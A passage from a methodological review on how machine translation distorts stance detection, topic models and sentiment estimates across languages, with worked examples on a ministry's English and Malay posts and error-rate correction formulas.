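Little of this applies directly to short posts. News outlets supplied 60% of the pages and social media only 2%. An article normally names its target in full and makes its point more than once, so a classifier can often identify the stance correctly despite one badly translated sentence. When the researchers gave the two Qwen models only the first 512 tokens of each page, F1 fell by 0.03 and 0.01. The comment about the minister has only two short sentences, so one wrong pronoun is enough to obscure its target.

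The labels also hide a translation error that matters for posts, because coders used "does not support" for pages that debunked a narrative, covered it neutrally or were about something else. If translation turned an attack on a narrative into a neutral report, the correct label would stay the same. A classifier that distinguishes "against" from "neutral" would mislabel the translation, and machine translation often caused a drift towards neutral in the sentiment studies.

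*SWARM* shows that classifiers have trouble with reported opinions even before translation makes them harder to recognise. The smaller language models often labelled a page as supporting a narrative when it only discussed it. Human coders had similar trouble. When two disagreed, a third chose "does not support" 62% of the time.

### Attitudes to language in Luxembourg

Milano and colleagues studied comments that are closer to social media posts. They took 300 Luxembourgish comments from the website of the broadcaster RTL, half of them about language use in the country, and split them into 1,524 sentences. Two of the researchers sorted the sentences by the attitude to language they expressed, if any. The categories included fears that Luxembourgish is dying out and demands that residents integrate by learning it. These categories differ from "for" and "against" but depend on similar clues,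 such as who "we" are and whom the writer blames.

The researchers labelled the original Luxembourgish comments, so their labels do not favour translation. They then gave four language models the comments in Luxembourgish and in Google Translate's German, French and English versions, some of which they had corrected by hand. The table shows weighted F1, an average in which common labels count for more.

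| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Magistral Small | Qwen3-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Luxembourgish | 0.537 | 0.558 | 0.436 | 0.500 |
| German | 0.518 | 0.551 | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| French | 0.507 | 0.585 | 0.461 | 0.532 |
| English | 0.490 | 0.596 | 0.462 | 0.514 |

Translation into English raised GPT-5's score by about four points and lowered DeepSeek's by about five. A team that tested only one of these models could conclude that translation raises scores or that it lowers them, depending on which model it chose.

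Milano and colleagues also checked whether better translations would help. For about 820 sentences, they corrected only the country and language names that Google had mistranslated. For about 700 others, they corrected the translations more thoroughly, including passages that expressed attitudes to language. The two sets contain different sentences, so each English score should be compared with the original score beside it.

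| Model | Original, first set | Machine-translated English | Original, second set | Corrected English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| Magistral Small | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.755 | 0.767 | 0.661 | 0.740 |

(These scores are higher than those in the first table, probably because they include the comments on other subjects, where "no attitude to language" was always the right answer.)

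If translation errors lowered scores much, models should have gained more over the original text from corrected English than from machine-translated English. Only Qwen did, and its score on the original was unusually low in the second set. GPT-5's gain from English fell from 3.2 points with the machine translation to 0.3 with the corrected one.

Uncorrected translation may still be harmful. Languages are the main targets in these comments, and the researchers had corrected mistranslated language names even in the "machine-translated" set. An ordinary pipeline would leave those errors in.

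Milano and colleagues recommend keeping the original text because translation brought little improvement, added noise they could not fully remove, and did not fully preserve the comments' social meaning. They suggest that the models handled Luxembourgish partly because it resembles German and French. They also kept the commenters' original spelling, because Luxembourgish spelling is not fully standardised in practice and a writer's choices can express an attitude to the language. Those choices are lost in English translation. This loss is a strong argument against translating comments about Luxembourgish, but it would matter less for comments on other topics, such as bus fares.

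### Direct tests on social media posts

Few studies have compared a classifier's results on posts that native speakers labelled for stance in the original language with its results on English translations of those posts. Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *SCRum-9*. They collected 7,516 replies to tweets that spread rumours, in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. At least two native speakers labelled each reply as confirming the rumour, rejecting it, questioning it or only commenting.

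The researchers gave five open language models the non-English replies, both in the original language and in English from Google Translate. They found that translation improved results in relatively high-resource languages with reliable translation. This is useful for studying one such language, but when languages are compared, a method that helps only some of them can widen the gap in accuracy.

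All five models were small, with three to nine billion parameters, and may have processed English better than the other languages. If so, stronger multilingual models would benefit less from translation. The *SWARM* results fit this explanation, since the two open Qwen models did slightly better on the translations and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the originals. GPT-5's results on Luxembourgish do not fit it.

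Disagreement among labellers also limits how small an effect such a test can detect. Labellers agreed on 55% of the replies on average, ranging from 40% in German to 62% in French. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) reported an F1 of 0.53 for Gemma 2, the best of the three language models they tested. The score rose to 0.63 when they also accepted the labellers' second choices. A loss of two or three points from translation would be hard to detect with that much uncertainty.

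Other datasets could support a direct test, but researchers have mostly used them for different questions. In *X-stance*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2020) collected 67,000 comments by Swiss election candidates in German, French and Italian, and tested whether a multilingual model could apply what it learned in one language to another. In *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Stance Detection with Sentiment-Based Pre-Training*, Hardalov, Arora and colleagues (2021) combined 15 datasets in 12 languages to study how models learn from few labelled examples. *Zero-shot cross-lingual stance detection via adversarial language adaptation* uses translation to produce extra training data about vaccines.

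The Arabic tweets in *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a stance detection competition, look especially useful for testing the effects of translation. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, reports that the 4,121 tweets in the original collection have separate labels for stance, sentiment and sarcasm. Researchers could translate them into English and measure whether stance detection loses more accuracy than sentiment analysis, and how much of the loss comes from sarcastic tweets.

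### Why translated datasets can't settle the question

Some multilingual stance datasets began as English tweets. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection*, Vasilakes, Scarton and Zhao (2025) used Google Translate to translate 1,778 English tweets with images into German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Chinese. They kept the English labels and treated the versions as identical in meaning, which makes sense because they were testing whether a model gives the same answer in each language.

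A test set machine-translated from English cannot show how well a pipeline handles posts that people wrote in other languages. The German tweets are American arguments translated by Google, so they lack German slang and slogans. Many concern American targets such as Joe Biden or the proposed merger of the health insurers Aetna and Humana. If Google reversed a tweet's stance when translating it, the German version would still carry the English label, and a model that classified the German correctly would be marked wrong. Translating these tweets back into English would be an easy test, as it was with the Reddit comments. Vasilakes and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation misses the natural variety of expression in other languages, but human translation was too expensive.

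The 14-language sentiment test avoided these problems by using different native posts in each language, but posts in some languages may be easier to classify than posts in others. A difference in difficulty explains why the classifier in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* did better on machine-translated sentences than on original English ones. In that dataset, 54.4% of the translated sentences expressed at least one value, compared with 28.3% of the English ones, and F1 tends to be higher when the category being detected is more common. When the two groups were matched on how many values each sentence expressed, the classifier did very slightly better on the English sentences.

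A fair test therefore needs each post in both the original language and translation, with a label from someone who read the original. The Luxembourgish study and *SCRum-9* both meet these requirements.

### Translating only the targets

Another design translates only the targets, not the posts. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (Steel and Ruths, 2026) applies it to 26 million posts by Canadian politicians, influencers and other public figures. A program first extracts the targets that each post mentions, such as a person or a policy. It translates French targets into English, so that *politique climatique* and "climate policy" count as one target. A language model then classifies the post, in its original language, as for, against or neutral towards the English target.

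The negation, irony and quoted speech in the post never pass through a translator. Errors in the targets are also easier to find. Steel and Ruths ended up with 11,736 targets, a long list but far shorter than 26 million posts. The transport ministry would need only a few, such as "the fare rise" and "the transport minister", and a bilingual employee could check them in minutes.

When one of the researchers checked the labels by hand, the model's F1 was 0.72 on 261 English post–target pairs and 0.69 on 94 French ones. That difference could be chance, and it is much smaller than the difference between written posts (0.78) and automatic transcripts of speech (0.51). But French is a high-resource language, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on Malay. Steel and Ruths did not test the model on translations of the same posts.

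The wording of the target can still cause problems. In Quebec, for example, *laïcité* often refers to a provincial law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. Translating it as "secularism" could merge posts about that law with posts about secularism in general, even though a person can easily support one and oppose the other. *Multilingual Target-Stance Extraction* (2025), which covers six languages, found that scores changed with the target's wording. It also found that when a program had to identify the target itself, that step was the main obstacle, and F1 for the whole task was only 12.78 out of 100. A team that chooses its targets in advance avoids most of that difficulty.

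The design also needs a classifier that works in every source language, and the errors of such classifiers differ between languages too. A 2026 comparison of English, Lithuanian and Russian by NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, found that language models were less accurate at detecting stance and sentiment in less-resourced languages. Additional training for the task narrowed the gap, sometimes enough to make small models competitive.

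## What translation does to topic models

Topic models ignore most of the details that sentiment and stance depend on. They count words regardless of order, and researchers usually delete "not" and other very common words before counting. If a translator misses the "x" in the Malay post about bus fares, the post's topic stays the same as long as "bus" and "fares" are translated correctly. But a topic model depends entirely on which words occur together, and translation can change those patterns for a whole language.

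### From word counts to topics

A topic model starts from a document-term matrix, a table with one row per text and one column per word. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Comparative Politics* (Lucas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "I support the Tories". Without the common words "I" and "the", its row has a 1 under "support", a 1 under "Tories" and a 0 everywhere else. Researchers usually also reduce words to their stems, so "fare" and "fares" share a column. Three invented English posts might give these counts.

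| Post | bus | fare | ticket | rain | flood | river |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most common topic model, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the collection. Each post is a mixture of topics, and the model expects a word to turn up in a post at this rate:

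expected share of the word = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the post × word's probability in the topic)

Suppose a post is 75% about fares and 25% about floods, and "bus" has a probability of 0.20 in the fares topic and 0.04 in the floods topic. Under the model, the expected share of "bus" among the post's words is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 16%.

The software has to work out both sets of numbers from the counts alone. A common method, Gibbs sampling, begins by assigning every word in every post to a topic at random. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them. The chance of choosing a particular topic is proportional to

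share of the post's other words now in that topic × word's current probability in that topic

Small added constants keep every topic possible. If three of the other four words in a post are in the fares topic and one is in the floods topic, the weights for "bus" are 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. "Bus" therefore has a probability of about 94% (0.15 / 0.16) of going to the fares topic. After many rounds, words that tend to occur in the same posts end up in the same topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics in advance and names each one after reading its most probable words and some typical posts.

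### Why an untranslated collection splits by language

Suppose the transport ministry adds its Malay posts without translating them. *Tambang* and "fare" hardly ever occur in the same post, so the model has no basis for grouping them in the same topic. It counts even *tiket* and "ticket" as different words. The model will produce a Malay topic about fares and an English one, and the split between them will reflect only the language of the posts.

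*Machine Translation Vs. Multilingual Dictionaries*, by Maier, Baden and colleagues, illustrates this with "university" and the German *Universität*. The English word occurs with "library" and "book", the German one with *Bibliothek* and *Buch*. The two vocabularies overlap only where words happen to be spelled alike, as with "professor". Languages in different scripts lack even this overlap. Lucas and colleagues point out that, in a collection of Arabic and Chinese posts about Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance documents in 2013, a topic model could not match his name across the two languages.

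Translation is simpler than the alternatives because it gives all the posts a common vocabulary and lets a team use an ordinary topic model. The team could instead fit a separate model for each language and match the topics by hand. But if the Malay model had no topic about late buses, it would be hard to tell whether Malay speakers rarely mentioned them or the model had divided the posts differently. Another option is a multilingual topic model. Some of these learn which words correspond from outside material, such as Wikipedia articles on the same subject in several languages.

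Researchers can also translate the list of distinct words instead of the posts. Lucas and colleagues describe this as much cheaper, since a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only one translation. But the translator has no context. *Tambang* would get the same English word in every post, and if that word were "mine", every complaint about fares would count as a post about mining. Maier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Reber in which translating isolated words gave results comparable to those from full translation, but its texts were web pages, not posts full of slang.

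### How translation splits and merges topics

Translation can split a topic by giving one concept two English words. Suppose English speakers write "fare", but the translator always renders *tambang* as "charge". The model may then produce one topic with "fare", "bus" and "ticket", mostly from English posts, and another with "charge", "bus" and "public", mostly from Malay posts. A ministry using the model might wrongly conclude that only English speakers care about fares.

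Inconsistent translation does less harm in this case. If the translator wrote "fare" in half the Malay posts and "charge" in the other half, both words would still occur with "bus" and "ticket", and the model would probably put them in the same topic. The harm is greatest when the wording differs consistently by source language, because the model is then likely to separate the languages again.

Translation can also merge topics by giving two concepts the same English name. Malay uses *bank* for the financial institution and *tebing* for the side of a river. The invented post *tebing runtuh lagi* means that the river bank has collapsed again. If it is translated as "the bank collapsed again", the model could group it with posts about loans and savings, and Malay speakers would seem worried about the financial system after a flood. In a long article, words such as "river" and "rain" would distinguish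 the two meanings, but a four-word post is too short to include them.

Words that the translator leaves untranslated or garbles can form their own topic. This happened in the study of tweets about electric cars, and the researchers dropped the topic. Dropping such a topic is reasonable if the aim is to describe the whole collection. In a comparison between languages, dropping it could introduce bias, because the discarded text comes mainly from the languages that translate worst.

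### Speeches in the European Parliament

De Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher (2018) compared machine translation with professional human translation in *No Longer Lost in Translation* to find out how much these problems matter. They used European Parliament debates from 2007 to 2011, which exist in English and most other official EU languages. They translated the Danish, German, Spanish, French and Polish versions into English with Google Translate and compared the results with the official English text. Each document was one item on the Parliament's agenda, and each language had between 2,148 and 2,347 documents.

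They first compared the word counts, using cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the rows of counts for the two versions of a document, then

cosine similarity = sum of (a × b) over all words / (√sum of a² × √sum of b²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the word counts in the two versions are in the same proportions and 0 if the versions have no words in common. Suppose the human version contains "fare" three times and "bus" twice, and the machine version contains "fare" twice, "bus" twice and "ticket" once. The similarity is (3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1) / (√13 × √9) ≈ 0.92, which is also the average de Vries and colleagues found.

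They then fitted a 90-topic model to each version. Topic 12 in one model may correspond to topic 45 in the other, so they had to match the topics. For each word stem, such as "agricultur", they found the topic in which it was most prominent in each model, then paired the topics that shared the most of these stems. Finally, they measured how closely each document's topic shares correlated between the two models.

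In *No More Cost in Translation*, Licht, Sczepanski and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with OPUS-MT, a set of free translation models. The table shows the averages for both translators and the lowest correlation for any single document.

| Language | Word counts, Google | Word counts, OPUS-MT | Topic shares, Google | Topic shares, OPUS-MT | Lowest document, Google | Lowest document, OPUS-MT |
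| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish | 0.915 | 0.902 | 0.809 | 0.788 | −0.059 | −0.075 |
| German | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Spanish | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.772 | 0.781 | −0.092 | −0.048 |
| French | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.761 | 0.801 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Polish | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.769 | 0.778 | −0.038 | −0.052 |
| All | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.782 | 0.785 | −0.092 | −0.075 |

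On average, the free translator did as well as Google, and the differences between languages are small. The order of the languages also depends on the translator. French has the lowest topic-share correlation when Google translates and the highest when OPUS-MT does. Even for Google alone, the order differs between papers. De Vries and colleagues originally reported 0.83 for Spanish, the highest of the five languages, but Licht and colleagues report 0.772. The two papers' word-count averages agree, so the difference probably arose in fitting or matching the topics.

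That discrepancy suggests that some of the disagreement between human and machine versions has nothing to do with translation. LDA involves random choices, so two runs on the same text can produce different topics. De Vries and colleagues started both models from the same random seed and attributed all remaining differences to translation. But the same seed guarantees the same result only if the text is identical. A better baseline would be the correlation between two runs on the human translation with different seeds. If that were 0.85, a correlation of 0.78 would look quite good.

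The vocabularies show signs of both merging and splitting. Google's translations from French contained 33,013 distinct stems, against 38,064 in the human translations, which suggests that Google often used one English word where the translators used several. Google's translations from Spanish contained more stems than the human ones, 40,524 against 38,014. De Vries and colleagues did not check whether the extra or missing words were mistakes.

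### What the averages hide

An average correlation of 0.78 can include documents with much lower scores. If 90 out of 100 documents scored 0.87 and the other ten scored zero, the average would still be about 0.78. Most of the 90 topics make up a tiny share of any one document, so each document's correlation depends mainly on its one or two largest topics. A value near zero therefore suggests that the two models gave the document different main topics, or that the matching procedure paired the wrong topics.

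Averages do not show whether the documents that went wrong are scattered at random or share a subject. A study of the whole collection would lose little if a tenth of the documents went wrong at random, but an entire subject could disappear if they were all about fishing. Averages can also hide differences between translators. Google and OPUS-MT had almost the same average similarity in word counts, but the worst document scored 0.475 with Google and 0.130 with OPUS-MT.

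The correlations have a more basic limitation for comparing languages, because they can stay high even when translation shrinks a topic's share. Suppose the fares topic takes up 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% of four posts in a human translation, and 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% in a machine translation. The correlation across the four posts is a perfect 1, yet the machine translation halves the apparent interest in fares. De Vries and colleagues chose correlations because they track patterns rather than absolute values. That suits a comparison of two models, but the ministry's table would consist of absolute values.

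Parliamentary debates are also an easy test. Their language is formal and standardised, and a debate repeats its main terms many times, so a few mistranslations matter little. Europarl, the source of the debates, exists mainly to train translation systems, so Google's and OPUS-MT's models may have been trained on some of the same debates. Much of the "Danish" or "Polish" text is itself a translation from English or another language, so the machine was partly translating English back into English.

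The 2018 results might understate current performance because the Google translations date from 2016, just before Google switched to neural networks. But OPUS-MT is neural and did no better on average, so better translation may not improve the scores much on material this easy.

### Free translators and classifiers

Licht and colleagues also tested whether free translation is good enough for classifiers. They used party manifestos, parliamentary speeches, and tweets by and to candidates in the 2014 European election. The 15 classification tasks included detecting sentiment, political attacks and impoliteness. For each task, they trained classifiers of the same design on translations from two commercial translators (DeepL and Google Translate) and three free models (OPUS-MT and two sizes of M2M100). On average, F1 was less than 0.01 lower with the free translators than with the commercial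 ones. The smaller M2M100 model did worst, scoring about 0.013 below DeepL.

Translating 18 million characters cost about €327 with Google and €2.36 with the smaller M2M100 model on rented hardware. At the M2M100 rate, the 971 million characters of Arabic tweets about COVID-19 that were too expensive to translate in full would have cost about €130. A team can also record exactly which version of a free model like M2M100 it used, but can't do this with a commercial service.

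The test shows that free translators can replace paid ones. It does not show that translation is harmless, because the classifiers learned from translated text, which off-the-shelf English tools do not, and because the main result is an average over languages.

Licht and colleagues also trained multilingual classifiers on the original texts, and these scored about 0.01 lower than the classifiers that used commercial translation. The results varied by task. For impolite tweets, F1 was 0.430 on the originals and 0.348 to 0.376 on the translations, which would make sense if translation softens rudeness. But for uncivil attacks in parliament, F1 was 0.503 on the originals and 0.541 to 0.560 on the translations. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases.

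### Tweets in Hebrew, Arabic and English

Tweets are a harder test for topic models than parliamentary debates. Maier and colleagues collected 34,973 tweets (12,379 in Hebrew, 13,478 in Arabic and 9,116 in English) about conflicts between Israeli settlements and Palestinian Bedouin villages in the West Bank. Because they had no human translations, they compared Google Translate with a dictionary of 4,081 concepts, each with a list of expressions in all three languages. The concept "hand-held guns", for example, covers "pistol", "rifle" and "AK-47". The dictionary converts each tweet into a series of concept codes and drops any word it does not list.

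A single tweet contains too few words to show reliably which words belong together, so the researchers joined up to five tweets by the same user to fit the models, then applied the models to the separate tweets. They analysed 5,479 news articles in the same way, but without joining any. Two of the researchers named the topics and judged which had the same meaning.

| | Tweets (30 topics) | News articles (25 topics) |
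| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by both methods | 10 | 10 |
| Partly matched | 4 | 10 |
| Interpretable with translation | 23 | 23 |
| Interpretable with the dictionary | 18 | 23 |

More than half of the topics in the tweets had no counterpart in the other model. The dictionary missed broad subjects such as human rights and spirituality because it was built for the language of conflict. Translation missed specific issues within the conflict, such as disputes over farmland and violence by settlers, and its topics were generally vaguer. One likely reason is that the dictionary is designed to merge related words. "Pistol" and "rifle" count as the same concept, so they strengthen the same topic, whereas in translated text they are counted separately and each occurs less often.

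This disagreement does not show which method is right. The same tweets can be sorted sensibly in more than one way, so there is no correct set of topics to check against. The amount of disagreement also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared which documents each model grouped together, the two methods agreed more on the tweets than on the news, the reverse of what the table suggests. They think this may be because long articles contain more side issues.

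Maier and colleagues checked the translations and found that Google sometimes translated the names of people and places and sometimes only spelled them out in Latin letters. It also cut some texts short and left parts of others in the original language. They considered these faults more likely to add noise than to cause major systematic errors. But the noise affects only the Hebrew and Arabic tweets, not the English ones, so it is uneven when the languages are compared.

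The dictionary produced more topics that came almost entirely from one language than translation did, which is the most awkward result for such comparisons. The three communities may really discuss different things, and translation may have blurred the differences, or the dictionary's word lists may not be equivalent and may have created false differences. Maier and colleagues leave the question open. A ministry that found a topic only in its Malay posts would face the same uncertainty.

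### Choosing the target language

Teams usually translate into English out of habit, but the choice of target language can affect the topics. Lucas and colleagues translated their Arabic and Chinese posts into English partly so that both sets would be translated equally. If they had translated the Arabic into Chinese, the untranslated Chinese posts might have dominated the model. They add that translating everything still does not treat the languages quite equally if the translator handles one much better than the other.

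Ozornina and Haim, in *Unpacking Translation Effects*, tested this idea with 1,880 United Nations documents that exist in both Russian and German. In one setup, they translated the Russian versions into German and left the German versions unchanged. In the other, they translated both into English. They fitted a separate topic model to each set and matched the topics with the procedure from the European Parliament study. The two sets have the same content, so their topics should be the same. They repeated the test with 217 journalistic articles in Russian and professional German translations.

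| | UN documents, in German | UN documents, in English | Articles, in German | Articles, in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared vocabulary | 60.1% | 82.9% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| Distinct words | 10,049 | 4,905 | 12,967 | 8,211 |
| Correlation of topic shares | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of word use within topics | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Translating both languages into English gave better-matched topics for both kinds of text, and this held for other numbers of topics. But translation halved the vocabulary of the UN documents. Some of the lost words carry cultural detail, such as *khorovod*, a traditional Russian circle dance, which became "dance around".

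Part of the advantage may come from English itself, not from translating both sides. German writes compounds as single words, so word counts miss the parts they share. Lucas and colleagues mention *Kirchenrat*, a member of a church council, and *Kirchenpfleger*, a church warden. In English, both would add to the count for "church", but in German they are counted as unrelated words. Two German texts with the same meaning can therefore share fewer words than two English ones, whoever translated them. Software for reducing words to their basic forms also treated the name of the social network VKontakte as a German verb and produced the non-existent word *vkontaken*.

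The test also favours translators that make texts more alike. The Russian and German texts have the same content, so any difference between their topics counts as an error, and a translator that used the same few hundred words for every text would score very well. Real posts by different communities differ in content, and a smaller vocabulary could erase some of those differences along with the errors.

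The lower scores for the articles are a reason for caution with informal text such as social media posts, which Ozornina and Haim did not test. Even with both sides in English, the topic shares of articles with the same content correlated at only 0.42, probably in part because there were few articles. Ozornina and Haim also found inconsistent spellings of names. Kyrgyzstan was *Kirgistan* in the German articles but *Kirgisistan* in those translated from Russian.

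The ministry's plan resembles the less successful arrangement, because it translates only the Malay posts. The ministry could also back-translate the English posts, so that both groups contain machine-translated English. That would make their wording more alike, but it would remove some vocabulary from the English posts and introduce errors into them.

An alternative is to let the wording of each topic vary by source language. The structural topic model, an extension of LDA that Lucas and colleagues used for the Snowden posts, can keep a separate version of every topic for each language while keeping the versions similar. Their example is news about Tibet, in which the Chinese state agency Xinhua might favour words like "oil" and "gas", and Agence France-Presse "culture" and "religion". An ordinary model might create two Tibet topics, but this one can keep a single topic with two vocabularies.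 It could likewise keep "fare" and "charge" in one topic, but it would not show whether Malay speakers talk about fares differently or whether the translator chose the words.

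## How unequal errors create false differences between languages, and how to correct them

A pipeline that mislabels individual posts can still get the overall share of negative posts right, because the posts it wrongly labels negative can offset the negative posts it misses. Whether they do depends on how often it makes each error and on the share of posts that are really negative. The tests of sentiment tools found that errors vary by language, so they may cancel out in one language and not in another.

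### From error rates to a false gap

Let *p* be the true share of negative posts, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The pipeline catches all the negative posts except the share FNR, which gives p(1 − FNR). It also wrongly adds the share FPR of the other posts, which gives (1 − p)FPR. The share it reports as negative, *q*, is the sum:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Suppose that 40% of the transport ministry's English posts and 40% of its Malay posts are negative. The Malay error rates below come from the invented table of 1,000 hand-labelled posts, and the English ones are also invented.

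| | English | Malay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share of negative posts | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 15% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Negative posts caught | 34% | 24% |
| Other posts wrongly added | 6% | 3% |
| Reported share of negative posts | 40% | 27% |

English speakers now look 13 points unhappier than Malay speakers, although the two groups are equally unhappy. The English figure is right only because the pipeline misses 6% of all posts and wrongly adds another 6%. In general, the error in a reported share is

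q − p = (1 − p)FPR − p × FNR

The error is 6 − 6 = 0 points for English and 3 − 16 = −13 points for Malay. The false part of a gap between two languages is the difference between their errors.

The balance also depends on *p*. If only 20% of the English posts were negative, the same English error rates would give a reported share of 17% + 8% = 25%, five points too high. A pipeline that gets the share right for bus fares may therefore get it wrong for another subject.

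If both languages have the same two error rates, the pipeline shrinks real differences but does not invent them. With the Malay rates in both languages, true shares of 40% and 20% would come out as 27% and 16%. The gap falls from 20 points to 11, but its direction is right. (It would reverse only if the two error rates added up to more than 100%, which would make the classifier worse than chance.)

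### Why equal accuracy is no protection

*Bridging Cultures in the Era of Big Data*, a framework for comparing social media text across languages, lists equal model performance as one of five kinds of equivalence researchers should establish. Equal accuracy is not enough to establish equal performance. In the next example, 40% of posts are again negative in both languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
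| --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rate | 30% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 28% + 48% = 76% | 16% + 60% = 76% |
| Reported share of negative posts | 28% + 12% = 40% | 16% + 0% = 16% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both languages, but the comparison is off by 24 points. In language B, every mistake is a missed negative post, so no posts are wrongly labelled negative to offset the misses.

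*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of prompts rather than languages. Crayton asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, followed up with various prompts, and used an automatic scorer to count unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 was 0.916 over 288 answers, which most researchers would consider good, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

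On 300 matched sets of answers, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt expressing confidence in the model than after a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero, so the scorer overstated it by 7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, not from people. The overstatement is better supported than the range in false positive rates, some of which could be chance because the smaller set had only 48 answers per prompt.

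### Larger samples and trends

Collecting more posts reduces only random error. With 1,000 posts per language, the ministry's false gap of 13 points would have a margin of error of about ±4 points. With a million per language, the margin would shrink to about ±0.1 points, but the estimate would still be centred on the false 13 points.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis that treated machine labels as correct. Even when the labels were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

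A trend within one language is safer than a comparison between languages, as long as the error rates stay the same. If *p* changes over time, then

change in q = change in p × (1 − FNR − FPR)

Suppose the true share of negative Malay posts rises from 40% to 50%. The reported share rises from 27% to 32.5%, so the ministry would correctly see an increase, but of 5.5 points instead of 10. The same true rise in English would be reported as 7.5 points, so the ministry still shouldn't conclude that English speakers' mood had worsened more.

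Trends can mislead when error rates change. If the translation provider released a better model and the Malay false negative rate fell from 40% to 20%, the reported share would rise from 27% to 35% with no change in opinion. New slang could have the opposite effect. A fare rise might also make people more sarcastic, so the error rate could change at the same time as the opinion the ministry is tracking. Using the same versions of the translator and classifier for the whole period prevents software updates from affecting the trend, but changes in how people write can still affect it.

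### Correcting the reported share

If the ministry knows the two error rates, it can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. Multiplying out the formula for *q* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

q = FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR)

and therefore

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 40% for English and (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 40% for Malay, so the correction removes the false gap.

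Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to use it and how uncertain it is. In practice the error rates are themselves estimates from hand-labelled posts. If the pipeline labels *n* posts in total, and the hand-labelled sample contains *m* negative posts and *r* others, then

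variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/r] / (1 − FNR − FPR)²

The standard error is the square root of this, and the 95% margin is about twice the standard error. Suppose the ministry has 100,000 Malay posts and speakers label a random 500, of which 200 are negative and 300 are not. The corrected share is 40%, plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 labels, so adding a million unlabelled posts would hardly reduce it.

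Small validation samples can make the corrected estimate too imprecise to be useful. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in a survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the interval runs from below zero to nearly 10%. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, which left the false positive rate very uncertain. Crayton had a similar problem with 48 labels per prompt. For one pair of prompts, the difference was 11.3 points using the scorer and 7.0 using the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

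The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a false negative rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. If the two rates add up to 100%, the labels contain no information about the true share and the formula divides by zero.

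The formula can give an impossible answer. If the pipeline labelled 4% of posts negative and the estimated false positive rate was 5%, the corrected share would be below zero. This can happen by chance or because the error rates were estimated on posts unlike the ones under study.

### Why each language needs its own error rates

It is tempting to label one mixed sample and apply its average error rates to every language. In the ministry's case, the averages would be a false negative rate of 27.5% and a false positive rate of 7.5%. The "corrected" shares would then be

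English: (0.40 − 0.075) / 0.65 = 50%

Malay: (0.27 − 0.075) / 0.65 = 30%

The correction has widened the false gap from 13 points to 20. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group with its own error rates unless there is good reason to think the rates are the same, which there usually isn't for translated posts.

Using error rates from an earlier study of the same language is risky too, because they depend on the translator, the classifier, the subject and the kind of text. Rates measured on Malay news articles could be far too low for posts full of shorthand.

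A team without hand-labelled posts can at least try a range of plausible error rates. If the Malay false positive rate is 5% and the false negative rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, a reported share of 27% could mean a true share of anywhere from 29% to 49%. The ministry could not tell whether Malay speakers were happier than English speakers, even if it knew the English share exactly.

### Combining machine labels with a random sample

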